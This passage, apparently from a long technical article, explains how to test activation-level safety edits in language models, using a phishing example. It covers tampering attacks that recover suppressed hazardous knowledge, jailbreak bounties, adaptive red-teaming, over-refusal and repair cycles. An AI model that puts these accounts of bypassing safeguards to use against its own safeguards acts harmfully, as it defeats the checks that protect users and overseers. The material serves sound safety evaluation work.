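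The conclusion also applies only to changes of the size and in the place tested. In the earlier toy example, a sentence produces the activation (3, 4) after a direct request and (1.5, 5) after a long conversation. The first activation has length 5, so a 6% limit allows changes of up to 0.3, but the second activation is 1.8 away. Even if no change within the limit produces a phishing message, the model might still produce one after the long conversation.

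A passed test therefore shows only that this search found no change that led to a harmful answer with these requests, at this layer and within this limit. The search may have missed a change that exists. The test also covered only 60 requests. If they were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of requests that the same search could break would still be 4.9%.

The engineers can make a pass more informative by measuring how far real rewordings, translations and conversations move the activations, and testing changes at least that large. They should keep raising the limit on the size of the changes until the model produces the harm or its output stops making sense. If neither happens, they should suspect that the search isn't working properly. They also need to run the same test on the unedited model.

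### Can tampering put a limit on what prompts can do?

Testers can go further and change the weights, which is called tampering. This is a realistic attack on a model with published weights. For a model that stays on the company's servers, tampering could still serve as a stress test that goes beyond the attacks the model is expected to face.

Someone who can change the weights can also leave them unchanged and write a prompt, so the best possible attack with access to the weights is at least as strong as the best possible prompt. But testers run particular attacks, which may be much weaker than the best one, so a failed tampering attack doesn't guarantee that every prompt will fail.

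Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in practice in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods, including RR and RMU, to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, producing 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly by the best version from each of three methods. Guessing would give about 25%.

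| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR, trained to resist fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering recovered about nine tenths of the accuracy lost under RR, although RR had seemed to remove the knowledge almost completely when tested with prompts alone. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. The models are very unlikely to have learned the hazardous material from those examples, so most of it must still have been in the models.

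On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. It also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. In a separate experiment with jailbreaks, the same was true of eight of the nine models, and the ninth already complied with everything.

So the limit held fairly well, but under conditions that a claim about phishing may not meet:

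- The prompt attacks used a single message. A commercial attack that works through a conversation was often stronger than fine-tuning.
- Each prompt attack had to work on many questions at once. An attacker who searches separately for each request could do better.
- Tampering and prompts targeted the same task. Results on one set of biology questions predicted little about a different biology test.
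- All the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 65 also included eight stages of training for each method, so they are far from 65 independent checks.

Che and colleagues present their limit as an empirical one, and testers should treat it that way. Its value also depends on how hard someone tried to tamper with the model. In the earlier result on a hidden ability, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% after RR. The tasks differ, but anyone who had seen only that result would have thought RR was resistant to fine-tuning.

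In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They tested 21 open models with nine kinds of tampering and counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. Without that condition, an attack can produce a model that agrees to every request but is too damaged to give useful help. Qwen3-8B's score on the general test, for example, fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers tuned an attack for harmfulness alone.

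All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, under the attack that worked best on each. They included the RR version of Llama-3-8B that stayed flat in Jiang and colleagues' survey. The two results are compatible because the survey changed only the activations of released models and didn't fine-tune them. But the survey's result alone would badly mislead a company that publishes its weights.

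For a company that keeps its weights private, the limit is usually too high to be useful. If fine-tuning makes nearly every model comply, the test can't distinguish an edit that stops most phishing prompts from one that stops none. A low score under tampering would be much better evidence. TAR came closest to one in both studies, but the TAR models also did much worse on ordinary tasks. In one study, accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed at 36% under the worst attack, but the conversation score was 1.2 out of 10, against 7.8 for the original model. In the other, Hossain and colleagues found that the released TAR model lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 but scored 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% without the defence.

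## What does a wider edit cost on harmless requests?

A model that refuses every request never writes a phishing message, so its coverage is 100%. A coverage figure therefore means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses or answers uselessly. A harm with several internal representations may need a wide edit, but changing more activations is also likely to affect more harmless requests, so the over-refusal rate matters most for wide edits.

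Real models can come close to refusing everything on some kinds of input. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then in an encoded form that the models could still read. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In the encoded form it refused 99% of both. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91% of the encoded harmful requests but only 30% of the harmless ones. A test with harmful requests alone would rate Llama slightly safer, although its refusals no longer depended on what the user wanted. The researchers compare models by

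harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

On encoded requests, the gap was 0 points for Llama and 61 points for Qwen. None of these models had an activation-level edit, but engineers can calculate the same gap for a model that has one.

The researchers' yes-or-no jailbreak judge wrongly flagged 61% to 70% of the answers to plain harmless requests as successful jailbreaks, so they reported no attack success rates.

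### Near neighbours of the harm

A sample of ordinary traffic shows how much an edit degrades responses for the typical user. The tester should also include near neighbours, which are harmless requests that resemble the harm in subject or wording. For phishing, these include requests to explain how to recognise a phishing email, write a bank's genuine password reminder or warn staff about a current scam. An edit is likely to degrade responses to these requests first, because their activations probably lie close to those of phishing requests. Ordinary traffic may contain too few of them to show the damage.

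General tests can miss refusals of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that two defences against jailbreaks refused less than 1% of science, mathematics and programming questions on average. The same defences raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe.

Near neighbours should also be tested in the same translations, rewordings and long conversations as the harmful requests. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes an edit that strengthens refusal only when a detector fires. At first the detector fired on 78% of harmless prompts inside a jailbreak wrapper, so it was apparently reacting to the wrapper. The rate fell to 0% after the researchers added "hard negatives", harmless examples that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

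Training on near neighbours can help a whole model in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose training data includes harmless requests chosen to contrast with harmful ones. The first version refused all the plain harmful requests and 45% of the harmless ones, while the final version refused 96% of the harmful requests and 16% of the harmless ones. But prompts used in training can't also serve as an independent test. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the text on which representation rerouting (RR) trains the model to keep its original activations, so a good XSTest score for RR would prove little.

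XSTest is also too easy for many current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of prompts in FalseReject, a newer set. The paper also separates refusals by the model from blocks by other parts of the product. On a hard set of harmless prompts, an input classifier blocked 17.4% before they reached Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. A company that combines an edit with a detector also needs to measure refusals and blocks separately.

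### Two measurements of representation rerouting

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. RR raised refusals from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3. The increase on Mistral is seven requests and could be chance, but the 20 extra refusals on Llama-3 are less likely to be. RR hardly changed the models' ability. Conversation scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 out of 10 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama-3, and the average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most half a point.

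The July 2024 check that broke the Llama-3 version with ordinary tokens gave a much worse figure. On OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts designed to provoke mistaken refusals, the original Llama-3 refused 4% of prompts and the version with RR refused 38.5%. The check did not cover Mistral.

Both results can be right, because near neighbours make up most of OR-Bench and only part of WildChat. If s is the share of near neighbours in some traffic,

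overall refusal rate = s × rate on near neighbours + (1 − s) × rate on everything else

If RR raises refusals by 34.5 points on near neighbours and not at all elsewhere, a 4-point rise on WildChat would mean that about 12% of its requests are near neighbours of some harm (4 / 34.5). The true share could be lower, since RR may also cause refusals elsewhere. When the same tester tried 200 WildChat requests, refusals rose from 5.5% to 9%, close to the increase Zou and colleagues found, so the choice of requests explains most of the difference. One of the newly refused requests was for websites with free e-books, for which the original model had suggested Project Gutenberg.

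Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on both models in *X-Boundary*. They retrained RR with harmful multi-turn conversations added, so their figures don't describe the released versions exactly. Refusals on OR-Bench rose from 8% to 36% on Llama-3 and from 4% to 55% on Mistral. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than one point on each, so an engineer who checked only MMLU would have missed the rise in refusals.

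### Stronger edits and broken text

Engineers can choose the strength of a run-time edit. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) added refusal vectors to two 8-billion-parameter models at every whole-number strength up to 8. For each harmless prompt that the model normally answered, they recorded the lowest strength that produced a readable refusal. The table gives the median for a vector built from all their safety datasets combined.

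| Harmless prompts | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 1 | 2 |
| XSTest | 3 | 4 |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 5 | 6 |

Most OR-Bench prompts trigger a refusal from Tülu 3 at a strength of 3 or lower, but engineers who tested only ordinary instructions might think 3 was safe. The study doesn't show whether 3 is enough to stop a harm, because on harmful requests the researchers subtracted the vector to make the models comply. To choose a strength, the engineers would have to test adding the vector on both harmful and harmless requests.

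Applying an edit too strongly can garble the model's output. On Tülu 3, fewer than 5% of prompts produced degenerate text at some strength, regardless of which examples the vector came from. On Llama 3.1, the share ranged from about 3% to 41%, depending on the examples. Trained edits can cause the same problem. Yousefpour and colleagues report that their method garbled the answers to 3 of 320 harmful prompts on Llama-3 but produced more garbled text on Mistral. They suspect that Mistral needed a heavier edit because it was less safe to begin with.

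A judge that looks only for harm will pass gibberish. On a harmless request gibberish is a failure, and a search for phrases such as "I can't" won't find it. Zou and colleagues therefore also checked the perplexity of RR's answers:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If a language model gives each token in an answer a probability of 1/10, the answer's perplexity is 10. If each probability is 1/5,000, the perplexity is 5,000 and the text is probably garbled. Measuring perplexity would not catch a fluent but useless answer, such as the chicken recipe that one probe-trained model gave when asked about a bomb.

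Phrase searches also miscount refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reported a refusal rate for GPT-5 mini of 32.8% using a phrase search and 20.9% using judges who read the answers. The search overcounted because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. Claude Opus 5 refuses in a more conversational style, and the search undercounted its refusals, finding 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%. It is safer to have a person or a tested judge decide whether each harmless request got a useful answer.

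Yang and colleagues built a penalty for broken text into their score for steering methods. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the intended concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the score is

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or zero if any rating is zero

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. The targets were general concepts rather than harms, but the same rule would give a phishing edit no credit for answering a harmless request with fluent text that ignores the question.

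### Changes in other safety behaviour

An edit can also leave harmless requests answered but change the answers. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small models on refusal, bias or hallucination and measured what happened to other kinds of behaviour. They summarise the unintended changes as

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Squaring the changes stops gains from cancelling losses. If four scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is about 7.

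Some individual changes were large. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's expressed political views by up to 25% to the right and another's by up to 28% to the left. Steering against refusal reduced performance on everyday morality questions by up to 26%.

The researchers didn't test the opposite edit, which adds refusal, partly because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse every prompt. Bodin and colleagues' results suggest that this happens only at high strength, so weaker edits still need testing. We can't predict the side effects of a phishing edit from Siu and colleagues' figures, but they are a good reason to check the model for bias and flattery before and after applying one.

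### Comparing two edits fairly

Suppose edit A has an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% and an over-refusal rate of 3%, while edit B has 2% and 12%. B may be the better method, or it may just be set to a higher strength. To find out, the engineers can weaken B until it also refuses 3% of harmless requests, then measure its ASR again.

Zou and colleagues compared RR with probes that stop an answer. They set each probe's threshold so that its refusal rate on WildChat roughly matched RR's, which was 6.2% on Llama-3. RR's lower attack success rate therefore didn't come from refusing more WildChat requests. They didn't compare the methods on near neighbours, where the refusal rates may not match.

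Engineers can also compare over-refusal between edits with equal ASR. Lu and colleagues' Llama-3 results allow this comparison because RR and their own edit, X-Boundary, performed equally well against one automated multi-turn attack.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ASR, multi-turn attack | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on PHTest, another harmless set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 8.0% | 13.7% | 68.3 |
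| Retrained RR | 16.5% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 67.7 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 8.0% | 28.7% | 67.9 |

X-Boundary uses RR's rerouting loss but also trains on near neighbours, keeping their activations in place and making the activations on refusals orthogonal to them. Most of RR's over-refusal was evidently avoidable against this attack, although X-Boundary still doubled refusals on PHTest. X-Boundary's developers ran this comparison themselves with a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive attack might reveal a difference between the two edits.

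A comparison at one setting can still mislead, because the better edit at 3% over-refusal may be the worse one at 1%. Running each edit at several strengths and plotting ASR against over-refusal is more informative. If one edit's curve is lower everywhere, that edit is better on these tests. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much over-refusal the company will accept. A trained edit such as RR has no strength setting at run time, so the engineers would have to train several versions.

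Yang and colleagues plotted such curves for general concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect, and no activation steering method had a stronger effect than a written instruction without also causing more side effects. A written safety instruction therefore belongs in the comparison, although the one Zou and colleagues tried on images and agents failed under attack.

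### When almost every request is harmless

Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for a phishing message and the edit wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses about 300 harmless ones (0.03 × 9,999). Even if it also refuses the phishing request, more than 99% of the requests it refuses are harmless. The over-refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for the edit to refuse only one harmless request for each harmful request.

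The refusals may also be concentrated in a small group. If near neighbours make up 1% of harmless traffic, and the edit refuses 36% of them and 0.5% of the rest, it blocks about 86 in every 10,000 harmless requests. About 36 of those come from the 1%, which would include much of what a bank's security staff work on.

These calculations count every refusal against the edit, including those the model would have made anyway. Compared with the unedited model, RR on Llama-3 adds about 400 refusals per 10,000 harmless WildChat requests. It lowers the success rate of plain harmful requests from 12.4% to 1.2%, which prevents about 11 harmful answers per 100 attempts. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, that is roughly 3,600 extra refusals of harmless requests for each harmful answer prevented. The figure would be about 490 if every harmful request came with the first words of the answer supplied,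 because RR stops this attack far more often than the original model does.

Neither WildChat nor the harmful test requests represent a particular company's traffic, so a company would have to substitute its own rates. It would also have to decide how many harmless requests it is willing to refuse to prevent one harmful answer. Refusing 3,600 seems like a lot to block a phishing email that a scammer could get from an unprotected model, but a company might well accept that many to withhold instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

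## How should an edit be tested after it is applied, and again after each repair?

Before they test anything, the engineers should write a claim that includes how many harmless requests the company is willing to refuse to prevent one harmful answer. If they write it afterwards, they can fit it to whatever tests the edit passed.

### Write the claim and freeze the edit

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) asks developers to begin by turning their policies into requirements, and recommends naming the people the safeguard has to stop and any assumptions about them. For the phishing edit, the requirement might read:

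- On a stated mix of English messages and conversations, the edited model gives a usable phishing message for fewer than 1% of phishing requests, and refuses no more than 3% of a stated set of harmless near neighbours.
- Nobody with a chat window, a description of the edit and eight hours can get a usable phishing message.

These are separate claims about coverage and worst-case coverage, and the edit may well meet only the one about coverage.

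Engineers should settle which borderline cases belong to the harm family before they count failures. For example, Anthropic has published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model should block. The list includes phishing that delivers malware, but fraud and scams without malware or another link to hacking are outside the classifiers' scope. A fake payroll email that asks for a password is harder to place, because the theft of login details is listed in a category of work that security professionals also do.

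Next, the engineers freeze the edit's weights or vectors, layers, strength and thresholds, along with the system prompt, sampling settings and judge. If someone adjusts the strength after seeing the results, the adjusted edit needs a new test. The engineers should also check that customers get the tested version. According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic regularly sends identical prompts to its own platform, Amazon's and Google's to check that its classifiers block the same content on all of them.

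### Hold out whole kinds

A "kind" here is a subtype of phishing combined with a way of asking for it, such as fake delivery notices requested over a long conversation. Holding out a kind means the engineers see no examples of it while tuning the edit. AlphaSteer did poorly on attack families missing from its training, which showed that holding out single prompts is a much weaker test.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping both the test requests and the process for generating them from the team that builds the safeguards. For the phishing edit, someone outside that team would list as many kinds of phishing as possible, choose the held-out ones at random, and keep much of the list secret for later rounds. The tuning data should leave out some subtypes and some ways of asking entirely. Otherwise, every held-out kind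 is just a new combination of subtypes and ways of asking that the tuning data already covers.

The sample size for a claim about untested kinds is the number of kinds tested, however many prompts each one contains. If eight kinds drawn at random from the list all pass, the 95% upper limit on the share of listed kinds that would fail is still 31%. The list will also be incomplete, which is one reason to involve attackers.

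### Run the tests, then let other people attack

The engineers first test the unedited model, so that they can leave out any kind of request it can't answer anyway. They then test the edited model on the held-out kinds of request and the near neighbours. Finally, people who had no part in building the edit run adaptive attacks on the edited model.

The attackers need a reason to succeed. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, drop those who do much worse than the rest, and hire no one who owns shares in the company. The attackers may rephrase a request or split it up, try the requests in any order, and use anything a real attacker could buy or find online.

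The results should list failures by kind, since an average can hide the kinds that matter most. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports violation rates of 0.00 on plain harmful requests in chat and 0.01 to 0.02 when the user adds a jailbreak, but 0.30 on a test of harmful tasks for agents, which is the figure a company needs if it connects its model to an email account.

Each failure also needs a record of how much effort it took to find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares safeguards by how often testers found a vulnerability and how quickly they found the first, over more than 1,700 hours of attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the independent tester FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differ by a factor of more than a hundred. For two of the four, FAR.AI's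 testers found no universal jailbreak for less than about $14,000.

The severity of each failure matters as well as the number of failures. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks grades each one by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. By that standard, one prompt that works for every kind of phishing is far worse than ten prompts that each work once.

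### What a repair does to the evidence

When engineers retune an edit using a request it failed on, that request becomes part of the tuning set. If the edit later passes on that request, the result shows that the repair worked there, and perhaps on closely similar requests, but it is no longer evidence of coverage. The same is true of every other request of that kind that the engineers looked at while making the repair.

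Suppose the first test of the phishing edit uses ten held-out kinds of phishing, with 100 requests for each. The model writes 60 phishing messages, 15 in each of four kinds. The engineers retune the edit on those four kinds, rerun the first test, and then test ten unused kinds from the reserve. These also produce failures, so the engineers repair the edit again and test ten more unused kinds.

| Share of requests that produce a phishing message | Before any repair | After the first repair | After the second repair |
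|---|---|---|---|
| First ten kinds | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Second ten kinds | – | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Third ten kinds | – | – | 5.9% |
| Fresh kinds with more than one failure in 100 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

If the company published only the results on known failures, it would appear to have cut phishing by more than 80%. But the rate on fresh kinds of phishing has hardly moved, at 6.0%, 5.7% and 5.9%, because each repair fixed the kinds it was tuned on and little else.

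With so few kinds, the engineers can't rule out a modest improvement. If four in ten kinds fail 15% of the time and the rest never fail, the average failure rate typically shifts by two or three percentage points just because of which kinds were picked. The engineers would need around 50 new kinds in each round to have even a fair chance of noticing that a repair had halved the rate. Thinking up that many is a lot of work, which is a reason to make a few large repairs instead of many small ones.

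The rise from 0.5% to 0.9% on the first ten kinds could also be chance, but the engineers should check which kinds account for it. If six of the nine failures are fake delivery notices, which had passed every earlier test, the second repair probably damaged something that used to work. Steering can have much larger side effects of this sort. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors meant for other behaviours raised the success of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, and attributed this to their overlap with the part of the activations that handles refusal. The engineers should therefore rerun all the old tests after every repair, including the near neighbours, because the easiest way to remove a failure is to make the model refuse more of everything around it.

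Some repairs fix more than the example that prompted them. Anthropic's February report notes that many of the jailbreaks its testers found exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing the known ones may also fix some that nobody has found. This is plausible, but the report says only that it may happen, and it concerns classifiers that read text. For an activation-level edit, such an effect would appear in the row for fresh kinds.

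For repairs made in a hurry, Clymer and colleagues suggest a check that takes less work. When a tester finds a working attack, the developer makes several variations of it and gives each to a different tester while applying the repair. This measures how well the repair stops people who start from the known attack, but gives little evidence of how well it stops people who start from a different one.

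### When to stop

Engineers who keep repairing and retesting will eventually pass by luck. If 20% of all kinds fail and the repairs don't help with new ones, a test on ten new kinds has an 11% chance of finding no failures. Over five rounds, each with ten new kinds, the chance of passing at least once is 43%. Engineers therefore have to fix the stopping rule in advance, as they do the claim.

A reasonable rule would require the rate on fresh kinds to fall from round to round, say from 6% to 2% to 0.5%, until it reaches the tolerated level. The engineers would then test the same frozen edit on a larger final set that they use only once. Results on the old tests and the over-refusal rate must stay within their limits. If the company makes a worst-case claim, outside attackers must also have used their whole budget on the final version without disproving it, and their methods should have worked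 on the unedited model.

With 30 clean kinds in the final set, the company could report the measured rate on those kinds and add, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in ten of the kinds on its list would fail. It could not claim a 1% failure rate on kinds it had never tried. That claim would require about 300 clean kinds if a failing kind might fail every time.

In the table, two repairs had no visible effect on fresh kinds, so a third of the same sort is unlikely to help. The engineers could instead change the method, restrict their claim to the kinds they have covered, or rely more on other safeguards.

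Any decision to stop testing is temporary. The AI Security Institute recommends making a plan before release to reassess the model regularly, because new jailbreaks appear afterward. The plan should also require retesting the edit whenever the company fine-tunes the model, even on harmless data, or adds a tool or a language.

### How the results enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The idea comes from older industries, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. At the end of the AI Security Institute's process, the developer combines its evidence and its plan for reassessment into a similar argument that the safeguards meet the requirements, and ideally shows it to outsiders.

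Clymer and colleagues wrote out an example for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause a large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above a threshold. Three claims support it:

1. Helping novices along one particular path is the only way the assistant could raise the risk that far.
2. With the safeguards in place, the risk from that path stays below the threshold.
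3. The safeguards will stay in place.

Tests of an edit would support the second claim only if the test requests represent what real users would ask, the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, the testers are more capable than the novices, and the model behaves in tests as it does in use. A held-out test helps only with the first of these conditions, so the other three need separate evidence.

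To get from test results to risk, the example measures the time that testers spend evading safeguards. If a novice could make Q useful requests a day to an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days in all, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where p is the probability that the novice has succeeded after that much time. Suppose the project needs 40 answers at two a day, and evading the safeguards takes 30 days in total. The novice then needs 50 days to reach the chance of success that an unprotected assistant would have given after 20. How much this lowers the risk depends on how many people would give up before day 50, which experts have to estimate. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

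The researchers' argument suits phishing poorly. The delay matters because their hypothetical project takes weeks and many answers, and they say the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. One good phishing message can do damage within an hour, so a safety case for the phishing edit would have to rest more directly on coverage, the number of attempts, and how far one working prompt spreads.

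### Other safeguards beside the edit

Suppose the company will accept a phishing message in answer to one phishing request in 1,000. With no other safeguard, the edit needs 99.9% coverage. If an output filter also reads each answer, the failure rate of the pair is

P(edit fails) × P(filter misses the message, given that the edit failed)

The filter may miss 5% of phishing messages in its own test, but the formula uses the filter's miss rate on the messages that get past the edit. The table shows how much the formula's result depends on that rate.

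| Share of the edit's failures that the filter also misses | Failure rate the edit may have | Coverage the edit needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, the same as no filter | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |

Multiplying the two separately measured rates assumes the last row. If the edit fails on 2% of requests and the filter actually misses half of the resulting phishing messages, one request in 100 gets a phishing message, which is ten times the limit.

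There are good reasons to expect the edit and the filter to fail together. The same team may have tuned both on the same examples. An unusual language or a long conversation can confuse both, and an attacker who sees only the final answer will keep searching until a prompt gets past both. To measure how often the filter misses what the edit missed, the engineers can run the filter on the edit's failures, adding failures from weaker versions of the edit if there are too few.

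A filter can also be absent, and then the edit has to meet the whole target alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, from the company's own disclosure, that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. No test of the classifiers themselves would have revealed this.

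Account bans limit the number of tries. If each try independently succeeds 1% of the time, a ban after five tries limits the chance of a phishing message to about 5% per account. The attacker can open another account, so Clymer and colleagues have a separate team measure how long that takes. In the main test, they tell testers when a ban would have happened instead of banning them, and add the measured time to their totals. Bans don't stop someone who copies a working prompt from a forum and succeeds on the first try.

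Rapid response, which means finding and fixing new attacks quickly, limits how long such a prompt keeps working. If scammers use it for 1,000 messages a day, fixing it within a day instead of a month prevents most of the damage. In 2025, Anthropic expected that strong, publicly known jailbreaks of its biological-weapon safeguards would be available on at most 10–20% of days. By February 2026, it knew of none that had become public in more than six months, but the ones its testers found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

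In Clymer and colleagues' design, bans depend on the classifiers flagging suspicious requests, and rapid response depends partly on the same flags, so four safeguards may amount to only two independent ones. A phishing request that the classifiers fail to flag can get past the filter, avoid a ban and go unnoticed by the people who would fix the problem.

### What developers do after release

Most published practice concerns classifiers and refusal training, but the methods would also work for an edit. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works on all eight of its biology test questions, and reports more than 100 active participants a month. Before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers, it generally runs a dedicated bounty on the new version, so that the repaired system is attacked again. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got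 answers to five biology questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), and covered only one of the products that use the model.

Reusing the same eight questions makes successive versions comparable, but the bounty then collects new kinds of attack without new kinds of request. A developer could, even unintentionally, train its classifiers to be strongest on them. A few secret questions that change each round would show whether that had happened.

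Automation may make it practical to attack every repair thoroughly. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human bounty entry on all eight questions against three successive generations of classifiers. The attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. The comparison is Anthropic's own, but if it is right, the time human testers need is no longer a good reason to skip the attack after a repair.

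Governments and other outsiders also test safeguards. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how testers from the two governments' AI institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release. They found a range of vulnerabilities, which Anthropic used to make repairs. In its first trends report, the UK institute found that safeguards were improving but that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

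No large developer appears to have said publicly that a deployed model relies on an activation-level edit. Public accounts describe detectors instead. Google has put probes into Gemini, *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses them to reduce computation, and NeuralTrust, a security company, describes a probe in Claude Opus 5 that reads activations on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier. The nearest thing to a deployed edit is Cygnet, the commercial model that Zou and colleagues built partly on circuit breakers. Developers don't disclose everything, and parts of Anthropic's report are redacted for public safety, so a developer could be using an edit without outsiders knowing.
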